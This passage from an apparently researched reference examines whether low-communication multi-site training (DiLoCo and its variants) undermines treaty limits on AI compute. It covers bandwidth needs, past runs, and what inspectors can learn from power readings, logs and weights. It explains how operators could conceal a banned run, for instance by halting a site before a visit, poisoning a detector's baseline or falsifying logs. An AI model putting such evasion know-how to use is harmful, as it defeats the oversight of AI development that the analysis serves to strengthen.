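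By 2026, suppliers were selling equipment for this purpose under the name "scale-across" networking. NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* recommends the company's own Spectrum-XGS line. In June, Shilov (2026) reported in *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers* that the chip company Marvell would have samples of its new long-distance equipment later that year. Smaller firms can buy such systems too. The cloud company WhiteFiber joined two data centers 83 km apart into one cluster, according to *Scale-across AI*, a case study by its supplier, DriveNets.

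The bandwidth in Epoch AI's design no longer looks extreme. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 Pbps between pairs of regions, up to eight times the figure in that design. Meta developed this network for Prometheus, a gigawatt cluster that spans several buildings in one larger region. Meta also plans to train across regions hundreds of kilometers apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. The engineering isn't finished, however, and Li and colleagues report that Meta's links between regions lose data packets more than 20 times as often as the network inside a building, and that each loss can delay the whole run.

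### Sites and cables that inspectors can find

Splitting a frontier run this way does little to hide it, because even the smallest site in Epoch AI's design draws about 300 megawatts and holds about 110,000 chips. Under the draft treaty, a cluster of that size would have resident inspectors whether or not it was linked to others. Epoch AI also considered spreading a run over more than 1,000 sites, and concluded that this would require different techniques and that very small data centers offer little advantage, except perhaps for concealment.

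The cables can be visible too. One researcher inferred that Microsoft and OpenAI were preparing for multi-site training from fiber contracts worth more than $10 billion and from permits to dig between particular data centers, according to Windows Central's *A researcher claims Microsoft and OpenAI may have cracked multi-datacenter distributed training*. But an operator doesn't always have to dig, because spare cables, known as dark fiber, may already be in place. Most American cities have spare fiber, and cables run along major roads, railways and power lines, according to Patel and colleagues. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to use dark fiber. Inspectors may therefore learn more from the equipment where the cables enter a data center. In Epoch AI's design, each site needs about 240 switches just for the links to its two neighbors.

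Finding such equipment won't prove that anyone is cheating, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to connect their sites. Shilov reported in November that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers (*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, 2026). Inspectors would need the operator to declare which sites take part in each run, because they can't tell from the link itself whether a run is permitted or banned.

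Visibility is a weaker safeguard for runs near the draft treaty's limit, which is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in about five weeks, at one step every 13 seconds. Over a 10 Tbps link, the exchange between sites would take about one second of each step. A single pair of fibers typically carries 20 to 60 Tbps, so an operator could put 250 chips in each of four ordinary buildings and connect them with existing leased fiber. The lease would stand out in a telecom company's records, since 10 Tbps is a thousand times the speed of a 10 Gbps business connection. But a government that controls the telecom company could keep those records from inspectors.

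## Low-communication training and the bandwidth it needs

When replicas combine their gradients at every step, a large model needs a link of about a terabit per second between sites. Low-communication training needs far less, because each replica takes many steps alone before the replicas exchange a summary of their changes. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. DiLoCo and its successors cut the traffic between sites by a factor of a hundred or more, so a few gigabits per second can be enough. However, the resulting model is often slightly worse for the same amount of computing.

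### The DiLoCo algorithm

DiLoCo puts one training loop inside another, as Douillard, Feng and colleagues explain in *DiLoCo* (2023). Replicas train separately in the inner loop, and the outer loop brings them back together. If H is the number of inner steps between exchanges and M is the number of replicas, one round goes like this:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data, using a version of the standard Adam optimizer. Replica m finishes with its own weights, θₘ.
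3. Each replica computes its outer gradient, the difference between the shared weights and its new ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The replicas average their outer gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. An outer optimizer uses this average to update the shared weights, and every replica starts the next round from the result.

The outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total, v, of the averages from earlier rounds:

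v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here μ sets how much of the old total carries over, and η, the outer learning rate, sets the size of the update. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested DiLoCo at different model sizes, with μ set to 0.9 and values of η from 0.2 to 1.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would set the shared weight to 0.92. Nesterov momentum, with μ at 0.9, η at 0.4 and no momentum from earlier rounds, lowers the weight by about 0.06, to 0.94. If the average stays at 0.08, the change grows to 0.09 in the next round and approaches 0.32 over many rounds. The shared weights therefore change faster when the average outer gradient keeps pointing in the same direction. Douillard and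 colleagues also tried plain averaging and Adam as the outer optimizer, and both did poorly.

The replicas exchange only one number per parameter. Each replica keeps its own Adam optimizer data, which makes up most of a checkpoint. For a model with one trillion parameters, an exchange at 16 bits per number is 2 terabytes, while a checkpoint is 12 to 14 terabytes.

Douillard and colleagues first tested DiLoCo on a small model with 150 million parameters. They trained it for 24,000 steps, then continued on eight replicas for 128 rounds of 500 steps each. DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary data parallelism with the same data and computing, and sent one five-hundredth as much data. Training a single replica for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

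Raising H, the interval between exchanges, from 50 to 1,000 cut communication by a factor of 20 and raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The replicas didn't need similar data. In most of the tests, each trained on a different cluster of related texts, and the final model was about as good as when the texts were assigned at random.

### The average data rate

The average rate at which a site has to send data is roughly:

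average rate = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (H × step time)

The table applies this to a model with one trillion parameters and steps of 10 seconds.

| Method | Inner steps per exchange (H) | Bits per parameter | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1 | 16 | 1.6 Tbps |
| DiLoCo | 100 | 16 | 16 Gbps |
| DiLoCo with 4-bit exchange | 100 | 4 | 4 Gbps |

A 25 Gbps link, which can move a run of this size in about an hour, could therefore also carry the traffic needed to train it at two sites at once.

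The formula leaves out a factor that depends on the number of sites. In a ring all-reduce among n sites, each site sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the update. This factor is 1 for two sites, 1.75 for eight and close to 2 for many sites. With eight sites, the DiLoCo rates in the table become 28 and 7 Gbps.

It also assumes that the traffic is spread evenly over time, but in the original DiLoCo the replicas stop and send everything at the end of each round. In the 16-bit example, a round of 100 steps lasts 1,000 seconds and the exchange takes another 1,000 seconds at 16 Gbps, so the chips would be idle half the time. Keeping the wait to 5% of the training time would require 320 Gbps.

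The same arithmetic applies to the DeepSeek-V3-sized model in the previous section. This table gives the total time two sites would spend exchanging data, not counting latency or computing time.

| Link speed | Every step, 16 bits | Every 100 steps, 16 bits | Every 100 steps, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Mbps | 1,300 years | 13 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 Gbps | 80 years | 10 months | 2.4 months |
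| 10 Gbps | 8 years | 29 days | 7 days |
| 100 Gbps | 10 months | 3 days | 18 hours |

At 10 Gbps, DiLoCo with 4-bit exchange cuts communication time from eight years to a week. A 60 Mbps home connection is still too slow for a model this large. Distance matters much less, because a 43-millisecond round trip across the United States is trivial when sites communicate only once every 100 steps.

### Sending the update in pieces

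An operator can avoid the burst of traffic at the end of each round by sending part of the model at a time. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, divide the model into fragments of a few layers and exchange them on a staggered schedule. With two fragments and H at 100, the replicas exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. This lowers the peak without changing the total traffic. A 108-layer model split into three-layer fragments has 36 of them, so the amount sent at one time falls by a factor of about 36.

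The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the updated fragment arrives a few steps later, the replica's own version has already changed, so the replica mixes the two:

new fragment = α × local version + (1 − α) × shared version

If α is 0.5, the result is a simple average. If α is 0, the replica discards what it learned in that fragment while waiting.

In the trillion-parameter example, each of the 36 fragments would be about 440 gigabits at 16 bits per parameter, and one would be due every 28 seconds. A 16 Gbps link could deliver each fragment just before the next one was due, about three training steps later. The chips would barely wait, and the link would need little more capacity than the average data rate.

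Douillard and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth Streaming DiLoCo needs if sites also reduce each number they send to 4 bits. To keep chips computing 95% of the time, models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters all needed between 1 and 5 Gbps. With data parallelism, they needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbps respectively. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement hardly grows with model size because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for communication. An operator who adds enough chips to keep the steps short loses this advantage.

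DiLoCo also needs extra memory to store the shared weights and the outer optimizer's running total. The original version needs 66% more memory for weights and optimizer data than data parallelism does. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of the extra data in ordinary computer memory and load one fragment at a time. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this adds only about 2% to the data held on the AI chips. An operator who can already train the model on one site's chips is therefore unlikely to lack the memory for DiLoCo.

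### Compressing the update

Quantization means storing each number with fewer bits. The 4-bit format in Streaming DiLoCo uses one bit for the sign and three for the exponent, so it rounds every change to a positive or negative power of two. The sites convert the numbers back to 32 bits before adding them, so that rounding errors don't build up in the sum.

Simple rounding may not work much below 4 bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) compared several levels of compression on a model with 2 billion parameters. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.09%. The loss rose by 32% with 2 bits and by 83% with 1 bit. The average score on text tests was 55.4 at 16 bits, 55.3 at 4 bits and 42.6 at 2 bits. Scores on image tests were a little more sensitive, falling from 36.6 to 34.4 at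 4 bits, mostly because of a drop on one test.

Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest changes or a random selection. Sending a quarter of them cuts the traffic by up to a factor of four, although the sites may also have to specify which ones they chose. The two methods can be combined.

Both methods lose information, and error feedback recovers some of it. Each site stores the difference between the update it computed and the one it sent, and adds this difference to its next update. Suppose a site sends only changes of at least 1, and one weight should change by 0.3 each round. The site sends nothing for three rounds while the stored difference grows to 0.9, then sends 1.2 in the fourth. Without error feedback, that weight would never change. According to Epoch AI, a similar method from Nous Research sends large changes first and accumulates the small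 ones until they are large enough to matter.

Developers can add these methods to DiLoCo. SparseLoCo, for example, combines infrequent exchanges with quantization and sparsification. Some researchers have tried sending just 1 bit per number, but Epoch AI notes that nobody has shown this to work at scale.

### Letting sites train at different speeds

In Streaming DiLoCo, all sites must still go through the training steps together, so one slow site can delay the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, removes this requirement. Groups of chips, called learners, each train a copy of the model at their own speed. A separate program, the syncer, maintains the shared model and runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

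After each step, a learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed. When a fragment is due for an update, the syncer collects it from the learners that have reported, combines their versions and sends the result back. Learners that have processed more data since the last exchange get more weight in the average. The syncer can proceed with only one learner, so training continues if a site drops out.

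If there is time to spare, the syncer waits briefly for more learners to report. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this with two types of Google chip whose speeds differed by 18%, plus an artificial variation of 10%. When the syncer waited for all eight learners every time, the system spent 84% of its time on useful work. When it took whichever learner reported first, that figure rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short wait raised the score to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy. An operator can therefore combine sites with different chips, including older ones.

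The researchers also changed how the syncer combines the learners' outer gradients, which point in nearly perpendicular directions and so partly cancel out in a plain average. With 16 learners, the average would be only about a quarter as long as each learner's own outer gradient. The syncer therefore averages the lengths and the directions separately for most of the model, which improved the results considerably with 16 learners.

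In these experiments, the model has 24 fragments of similar size, and each is exchanged every 24 steps. One fragment is therefore sent at every step and has two steps to arrive, which makes the traffic steadier than in the original DiLoCo.

### Bandwidth for a model with 5 billion parameters

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 90% of the time while training a model with 5 billion parameters. The table gives their results in Gbps.

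| Sites and step time | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sites, 1 second | 104 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| 2 sites, 5 seconds | 21 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 8 sites, 1 second | 183 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 8 sites, 5 seconds | 37 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

As the formula predicts, eight sites need about 1.75 times as much bandwidth as two, and steps that take five times as long need about a fifth as much.

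The formula doesn't exactly match the simulated figures. For two sites and one-second steps, it gives 80 Gbps for data parallelism, less than the simulated 104. A site can't start sending a gradient until it has computed part of it, which leaves less than a full step for the transfer. For Decoupled DiLoCo at 16 bits, the formula gives 3.3 Gbps, about twice the simulated figure. The simulation may count fragments that are in transit at the same time differently. Decoupled DiLoCo needs about 24 times less bandwidth than data parallelism by the formula, and about 60 times less by the simulation.

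Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives a larger contrast, 198 Gbps against 0.84 Gbps. These figures match the simulation for eight sites with one-second steps, 4-bit exchange and chips computing 95% of the time.

### Runs over real links

The same announcement describes a real run in which Google DeepMind trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Douillard says data centers can get this much bandwidth from existing internet connections, without a new network. The run used eight learners, with three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest.

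The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center, because each exchange took less time than a training step. Data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a large run with data parallelism would arrange more bandwidth. But an operator who wants to avoid new cables or large leases would have to train over links like these, and the test shows that Decoupled DiLoCo can work over them.

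Earlier runs used slower connections. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet on 1 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, replicas trained for about 38 minutes (100 steps) and then spent 7 minutes exchanging 8-bit updates. Synchronization took about 16% of the time, even though the developers used only two of the methods described above.

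Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model trained in a single cluster at around the same time with a similar amount of computing. So INTELLECT-1 performed poorly for its size but not for the computing it used. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in size and purpose.

Later runs have trained larger models. Qi and colleagues (2025) used DiLoCoX to train a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gbps links. At that speed, sending one uncompressed 16-bit update takes nearly half an hour, so exchanging updates at every step would have been far too slow. Covenant AI used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the internet with participants who did not have to trust one another. That run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and nearly half the draft treaty's limit of 10^24.

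Pluralis Research has shown that training over slow links can work without a full copy of the model at each site. It divided an 8-billion-parameter model by layer among distant machines and compressed the intermediate results they exchanged by up to a factor of 100. Each machine held only part of the model, so participants with little memory could join. The method also works better with larger models, because computation grows faster than communication as the layers get wider.

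### The cost in quality

Splitting a run across sites doesn't change the result with ordinary data parallelism, but with DiLoCo, replicas drift apart between exchanges, and averaging can't completely undo this.

Charles and colleagues made the most careful published measurements of how DiLoCo changes a model's loss compared with data parallelism. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, tuning the settings for both methods and using the same amount of data for each. The DiLoCo replicas exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss for four of the seven model sizes.

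| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The loss rises with the number of replicas, but the penalty shrinks as models get larger. With two replicas, the largest model in the table was slightly better than one trained with data parallelism. Charles and colleagues predicted this trend would continue, then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters to check. DiLoCo again did better than data parallelism, and it cut total communication by a factor of more than 100.

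Developers need a lot of extra computing to reduce loss by even 1%. Using the results of Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that an operator going from one replica to eight would need about 50% more computing to get an equally good model, which means more chips or a longer run.

This estimate compares eight DiLoCo replicas with one DiLoCo replica. A single replica with the outer optimizer did slightly better than ordinary training at every size, so the penalty against ordinary training is smaller. The table's underlying data also allow a rough estimate of how the penalty changes with model size. Going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters, with the data increased in proportion, takes about 3.4 times the computing and reduces loss by 5.4%. At that rate, making up the 1.1% penalty for eight replicas would take about 1.3 times the computing. The same calculation gives about 1.5 times for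 the model with 550 million parameters and 1.8 times for one with 90 million.

If this trend continues, a frontier developer would lose little by splitting a run among a few sites. These experiments don't test hundreds of sites, where the penalty could be much higher. They also used a short interval between exchanges, and longer intervals can make the model worse.

Tests of Decoupled DiLoCo support the same conclusion. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared training with eight learners to data parallelism on models of up to 9 billion parameters. With eight learners, the largest model scored 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 under data parallelism. The 5-billion-parameter model also did about as well on text and somewhat worse on images. More training seems to help. A 2-billion-parameter model was slightly worse than its data-parallel counterpart on both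 kinds of test when trained on 26 billion tokens, but slightly better on both when trained on 1.3 trillion.

Acker and colleagues (2025), however, found that their version of DiLoCo produced a worse model than data parallelism. Douillard, Rush and colleagues mention this result but report that their own models did about as well as the data-parallel one after further training. The DiLoCo model scored 18.6 on a test of expert knowledge, compared with 21.4 for the data-parallel model, and 35.4 on a mathematics test, compared with 23.8. With differences that large in both directions, a few benchmarks can't establish that the two methods produce equally good models.

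The evidence also comes from runs far smaller than frontier runs. One of the larger controlled comparisons used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3% of the draft treaty's limit. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralized runs at 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models.

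Much of that gap reflects how few chips the developers had. Epoch AI estimates that exchanging 4-bit numbers, and only a quarter of them, would let a project like INTELLECT-1 train a model eight times as large over the same links. If the training data also grew eightfold, the run would use 64 times as much computing. Continuing to train during exchanges could allow another fourfold increase in computing. Together these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, although Epoch AI cautions that developers haven't tested many of the methods at scale or in combination.

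Decentralized projects would struggle to gather enough chips for a run that large, and Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade. A government or company that already owns the chips doesn't have that problem. Its uncertainty is mainly about quality at frontier scale, and is much smaller near the draft treaty's limit. Covenant-72B would have needed only about twice as much computing to cross that limit. Epoch AI estimated that the network that trained the model ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which is fast enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days.

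## What an inspection of one site can show when the run is spread out

If inspectors visit one of eight data centers that are training a model together, the operator can stop the work there before they enter and let the other seven continue. The visit then matters only if the stoppage hurts the run or the building still holds evidence of the training.

### What the run loses when one site stops

With ordinary data parallelism, a site that drops out halts the others until the software removes it. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this halt. Its syncer, which maintains the shared model, has one part for each learner. When a learner disappears, its part stays in place and gives it zero weight in the average. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, this requires no restart or change of settings.

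After a short interruption, the learner resumes with slightly outdated weights, and the normal cycle of exchanges refreshes them within about 24 steps. After a long one, it needs a new copy of the model:

1. The returning learner connects to the syncer and waits for the next piece of the model, which carries a time stamp.
2. It requests the weights and optimizer data from another learner that has reached the same time stamp.
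3. While the copy is in transit, it stores the updates that the syncer sends out.
4. When the copy arrives, it applies the stored updates and starts training.

The developers allow 24 steps for this, so that the returning learner doesn't work from stale data. The copy is about as large as a checkpoint. For a model with one trillion parameters and steps of 10 seconds, sending 12 TB in 24 steps would require a 400 Gbps link. On a slower link, the other learners would have to wait for the transfer to finish. At 25 Gbps, they would wait about an hour each time a site returned.

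Leaving is easier, because a site that drops out has almost nothing to send. The other sites already have the model, except for that site's last few steps of local work.

The developers simulated chip failures to test the system's tolerance. They assumed each chip fails once a year on average, which in a cluster of 1.2 million chips means a failure about every 26 seconds. Each failure removes a group of chips for a random period. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for elastic data parallelism, which can drop failed chips and continue but has to pause the whole cluster to reorganize. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 98% and 88%. The failures hardly affected the model. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners scored 69.8 on text tests with or without the simulated failures of the largest cluster, and its score on image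 tests changed from 58.8 to 58.6.

Another set of experiments more closely resembles whole sites joining and leaving a run. The developers trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four learners and added up to 12 more for parts of the run, as if extra chips were available only at night. The extra learners were available for half of the total computing. Doubling the number of learners during those periods cut training time by 25%, and quadrupling it cut training time by 38%. Those are the largest savings possible in theory, so joining and leaving added almost no time. With data parallelism, doubling the chips saved no time. Test scores stayed about the same throughout, even though going from 16 learners back to four is a much bigger loss than an inspection at one of eight sites would cause.

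These experiments don't fully match the conditions of an inspection. The largest model in the quality comparisons had 9 billion parameters, and a 12-billion-parameter run tested only speed. The experiments simulated failures of single chips and never took a whole site offline for days. Each learner also trains on its own share of the data, so if one were offline for long, the operator would have to reassign its share or accept a slightly different data mix.

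If a long absence costs only the computing that the site would have done, the loss is easy to estimate:

share of the run lost = days absent ÷ (number of sites × length of the run in days)

If a 100-day run is spread across eight equal sites, stopping one site for three days removes 3 of the run's 800 site-days, or about 0.4%. The operator can make up for it by training nine hours longer. Three-day stops at all eight sites, one after another, would remove 3%. Even if inspectors closed one site for good on day 50, the other seven could finish the run about a week late.

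The loss is larger if each site holds only some of the model's layers, because the sites that share a copy of the model depend on each other. If eight sites work in four pairs, stopping one site also idles its partner. If all eight share a single copy, stopping one halts the run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites a system called SWARM that can limit this loss by reassigning work when machines in such a group drop out.

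Inspectors can't count on a visit to disrupt the run, so its main value is the information they gather.

### Three levels of access

How much inspectors learn depends on what the operator or the agreement lets them see. For example, eight sites with 50 H100-equivalents each could train one model for 100 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. Together they would perform about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the draft treaty's limit, but each site would contribute 4.3 × 10^23, less than half the limit.

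| Access at one site | What inspectors could find | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Walk-through with power readings | 50 chips, and probably whether they are training | Which run the work belongs to and how large the run is |
| Workload logs | 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP of training and regular exchanges with other sites | Whether the logs are complete and true |
| Weights | A model that took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or part of one | Where the rest of the training took place |

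### A walk-through with power readings

A chip count doesn't show what the chips are doing, so inspectors would also want power readings. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors would find it difficult to recognize training from power use alone if a government was trying to hide it. They expected it to be easier if inspectors could briefly see the operator's code, because inspectors could then record the power use of each type of work.

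Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They measured the power draw of one NVIDIA H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of readings, they could separate training from inference and from other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in their classifier's training data. The optimizer's update of the weights made training especially easy to recognize.

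That method needs examples of training to learn from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one that needs only examples of permitted work. Kimpson recorded the electric current that a chip drew while idle and during inference, and the system flagged later readings that differed. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. When bursts of training alternated with inference, it caught all 188 bursts, typically within 3 seconds.

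The system's weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the recording omits a permitted activity, constant false alarms alert inspectors to the problem. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the system can classify training as normal and miss it later, with no sign of a fault. Kimpson also used a single chip and a small model, with 168 million parameters.

Both of these experiments used a probe on the power supply of an individual chip. Inspectors are more likely to get a meter on the supply to a rack or a whole building. Such a meter can still pick up the rhythm of training, because chips draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange gradients, in a cycle of about a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. The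 detector works with an ordinary meter that takes two readings a second. On simulated data, it needed five minutes of readings to detect at least 96% of unconcealed training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Concealment can prevent detection in many five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of runs that used the most effective concealment method tested.

Spreading a run over several sites shouldn't remove the rhythm. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the chips within each learner still train in step, and only the exchanges between learners are loosely synchronized. A meter at one of the eight sites could therefore detect training about as well as it could detect a single-site run with as many chips as that site.

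But the rhythm is the same whether the site is doing a small approved job or an eighth of a banned one. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show which run a signal comes from or how large the run is. Some inference work also has a similar rhythm and could cause false alarms. Inspectors could try to estimate the amount of computing from total energy use, but Wasil and colleagues warn that these estimates are coarse and may reveal only large violations.

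A meter also records power use only after someone installs it. An operator with 24 hours' notice can stop training before inspectors arrive, so power readings are most useful at declared sites where a meter is always running.

### Workload logs

Logs can show what a site was doing before the inspection. At one of the eight example sites, a full record of jobs and network traffic would show 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP of training, with updates sent and received at regular intervals. That amount of training is below the limit, but the updates show that the site is training with other sites.

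In Decoupled DiLoCo, each learner records its own progress and the latest known step count of every other learner. The system also logs when learners fail or return, so that developers can replay a run exactly. If the logs haven't been falsified, inspectors at one site could use them to find out how many learners there are and how far each has progressed. If inspectors also knew the model size and batch size, they could estimate the computing used by the whole run.

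An operator who is breaking an agreement has no reason to hand over honest logs, and can delete them or change the software so that it doesn't keep them. Inspectors need records that the operator can't alter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organization RAND, describes three technical ways to get them:

- Security features inside the chips could log what each chip does. This would give the clearest view, but some existing chips may not be secure enough and would need replacing.
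- Devices on the network cables could copy the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.
- Power meters and similar sensors could estimate how much computing a site did in total. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, then check that the declared work accounts for the total.

Network devices would be especially relevant to a spread-out run if they also covered the links that leave the building. Operators could add some versions of these devices and the sensors to chips they already own, but according to the RAND paper, many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Staff interviews and whistleblower programs are closer to being ready, and a technician at one site may well know that it exchanges updates with seven others.

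### The model's weights

The weights could be the best evidence at a single site because they result from the training done at every site. With data parallelism or DiLoCo, each site holds a complete copy of the model. In the example, that model took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, eight times what the site's own chips could have performed.

Inspectors would have to show that this gap exists. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so a run of this size might train a model with 170 billion parameters on 3.4 trillion tokens. Fifty chips alone could have processed only about 420 billion tokens in 100 days, or 2.5 per parameter. A model trained on so little text would be noticeably worse at predicting it. If inspectors found in testing that the model performed like a fully trained one, they would have reason to think that the developer had also used other chips.

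Test results alone wouldn't settle the matter, because better training methods can also explain a good model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses an estimate that these methods currently triple training efficiency each year. Two years of secret progress at that rate would account for a ninefold gap. The operator could also say that the site never trained the model and only uses it to answer questions, which also requires a complete copy. Inspectors would then have to trace the model back to a declared training run.

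Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this by connecting the weights on a chip to a record of how they got there. It would work as follows:

1. At random times, software built into each chip saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. It also stores a hash, a short code that only that exact copy would produce, where the operator can't change it.
2. The operator keeps a training transcript, which lists the data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
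3. Inspectors select chips, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator has to produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them.
4. Inspectors pick a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, rerun the training between them and see whether they get nearly the same result. They do this on a cluster that both sides trust, so the operator doesn't have to reveal the data or the model.

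A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the copy saved from each chip holds only a fragment of the model. But each fragment contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on the whole history of the run. Shavit argues that an operator would find it very hard to invent a different history that ends in the same numbers, and that inspecting a single chip could therefore be enough to expose a large run.

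Shavit's proposal came out several months before DiLoCo, but the same logic should apply to a run at several sites. Inspectors could reproduce the training steps that a site takes alone between exchanges, because those depend only on local data, but not the changes that arrive with each exchange, because those come from data at the other sites. The check should therefore fail if the operator's transcript lists only the local data. A transcript that lists all the data should pass, but it would reveal how large the run is.

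With pipeline parallelism, inspectors lose part of this evidence because they can't test how well a few layers predict text on their own. They can still ask for the history of those layers, as they would for the fragment on a single chip. Shavit argues informally, without proof, that faking a fragment's history is about as hard as faking a whole model's.

The larger problem is that nobody had a reliable method for checking transcripts when Shavit wrote, and Shavit leaves this as an open research question. Researchers had already found ways to fool proof of learning, an earlier technique that lets developers show they trained a model themselves. Checking compliance with a treaty is harder, because the operator knows the true history and may be willing to use more computing on a fake than on the original run. Shavit suggests two partial defenses. Inspectors could require every run to start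 from random weights that they can regenerate, so that the operator can't present a long run as several short ones. They could also have the operator commit to the data before training begins.

Later work has developed the surrounding system further than the check itself. The 2025 RAND paper includes partial reruns among its methods but lists detecting faked data and code as an unsolved problem. The 2026 power experiments address the easier question of whether a chip is training at all. Inspectors who found a full copy of a banned model would have good grounds to demand an explanation, but they don't yet have a proven way to check whether that explanation is true.

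### How spreading a run changes the odds

A run at ten sites gives inspectors ten places to find it, but each visit may tell them less. The figures below are this reference's own calculation of how these effects balance. It assumes that:

- inspectors know of 100 sites and visit five different ones, chosen at random;
- all the sites in a run are equally easy to recognize, and success at one doesn't depend on success at another;
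- inspectors need to recognize only one site to expose the run, and they never accuse an innocent one.

If the run is at one site, the chance that inspectors visit it is 5 in 100, or 5%. If it is at ten sites, the chance that all five visits miss is:

90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 = 58%

Inspectors therefore have a 42% chance of visiting at least one of the run's sites, more than eight times the chance for a single-site run. But they may not recognize that a site is participating. If they recognize a participating site only one time in ten, the chance of exposing the run falls to 4.9%, about the same as for a single-site run that they would always recognize.

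The next table shows the chance of exposing the run for other combinations. The recognition rate is the chance that inspectors who visit a participating site realize it is part of a banned run.

| Sites in the run | Recognition rate 100% | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 19% | 9.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 42% | 23% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 25 | 77% | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |

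As long as the result is small, it is roughly:

chance of exposure = number of visits × share of sites in the run × recognition rate

Spreading a run therefore helps the violator only if the chance that inspectors recognize a given site falls by a larger factor than the number of sites grows. A violator who goes from one site to ten has to cut that chance to less than a tenth of what it was.

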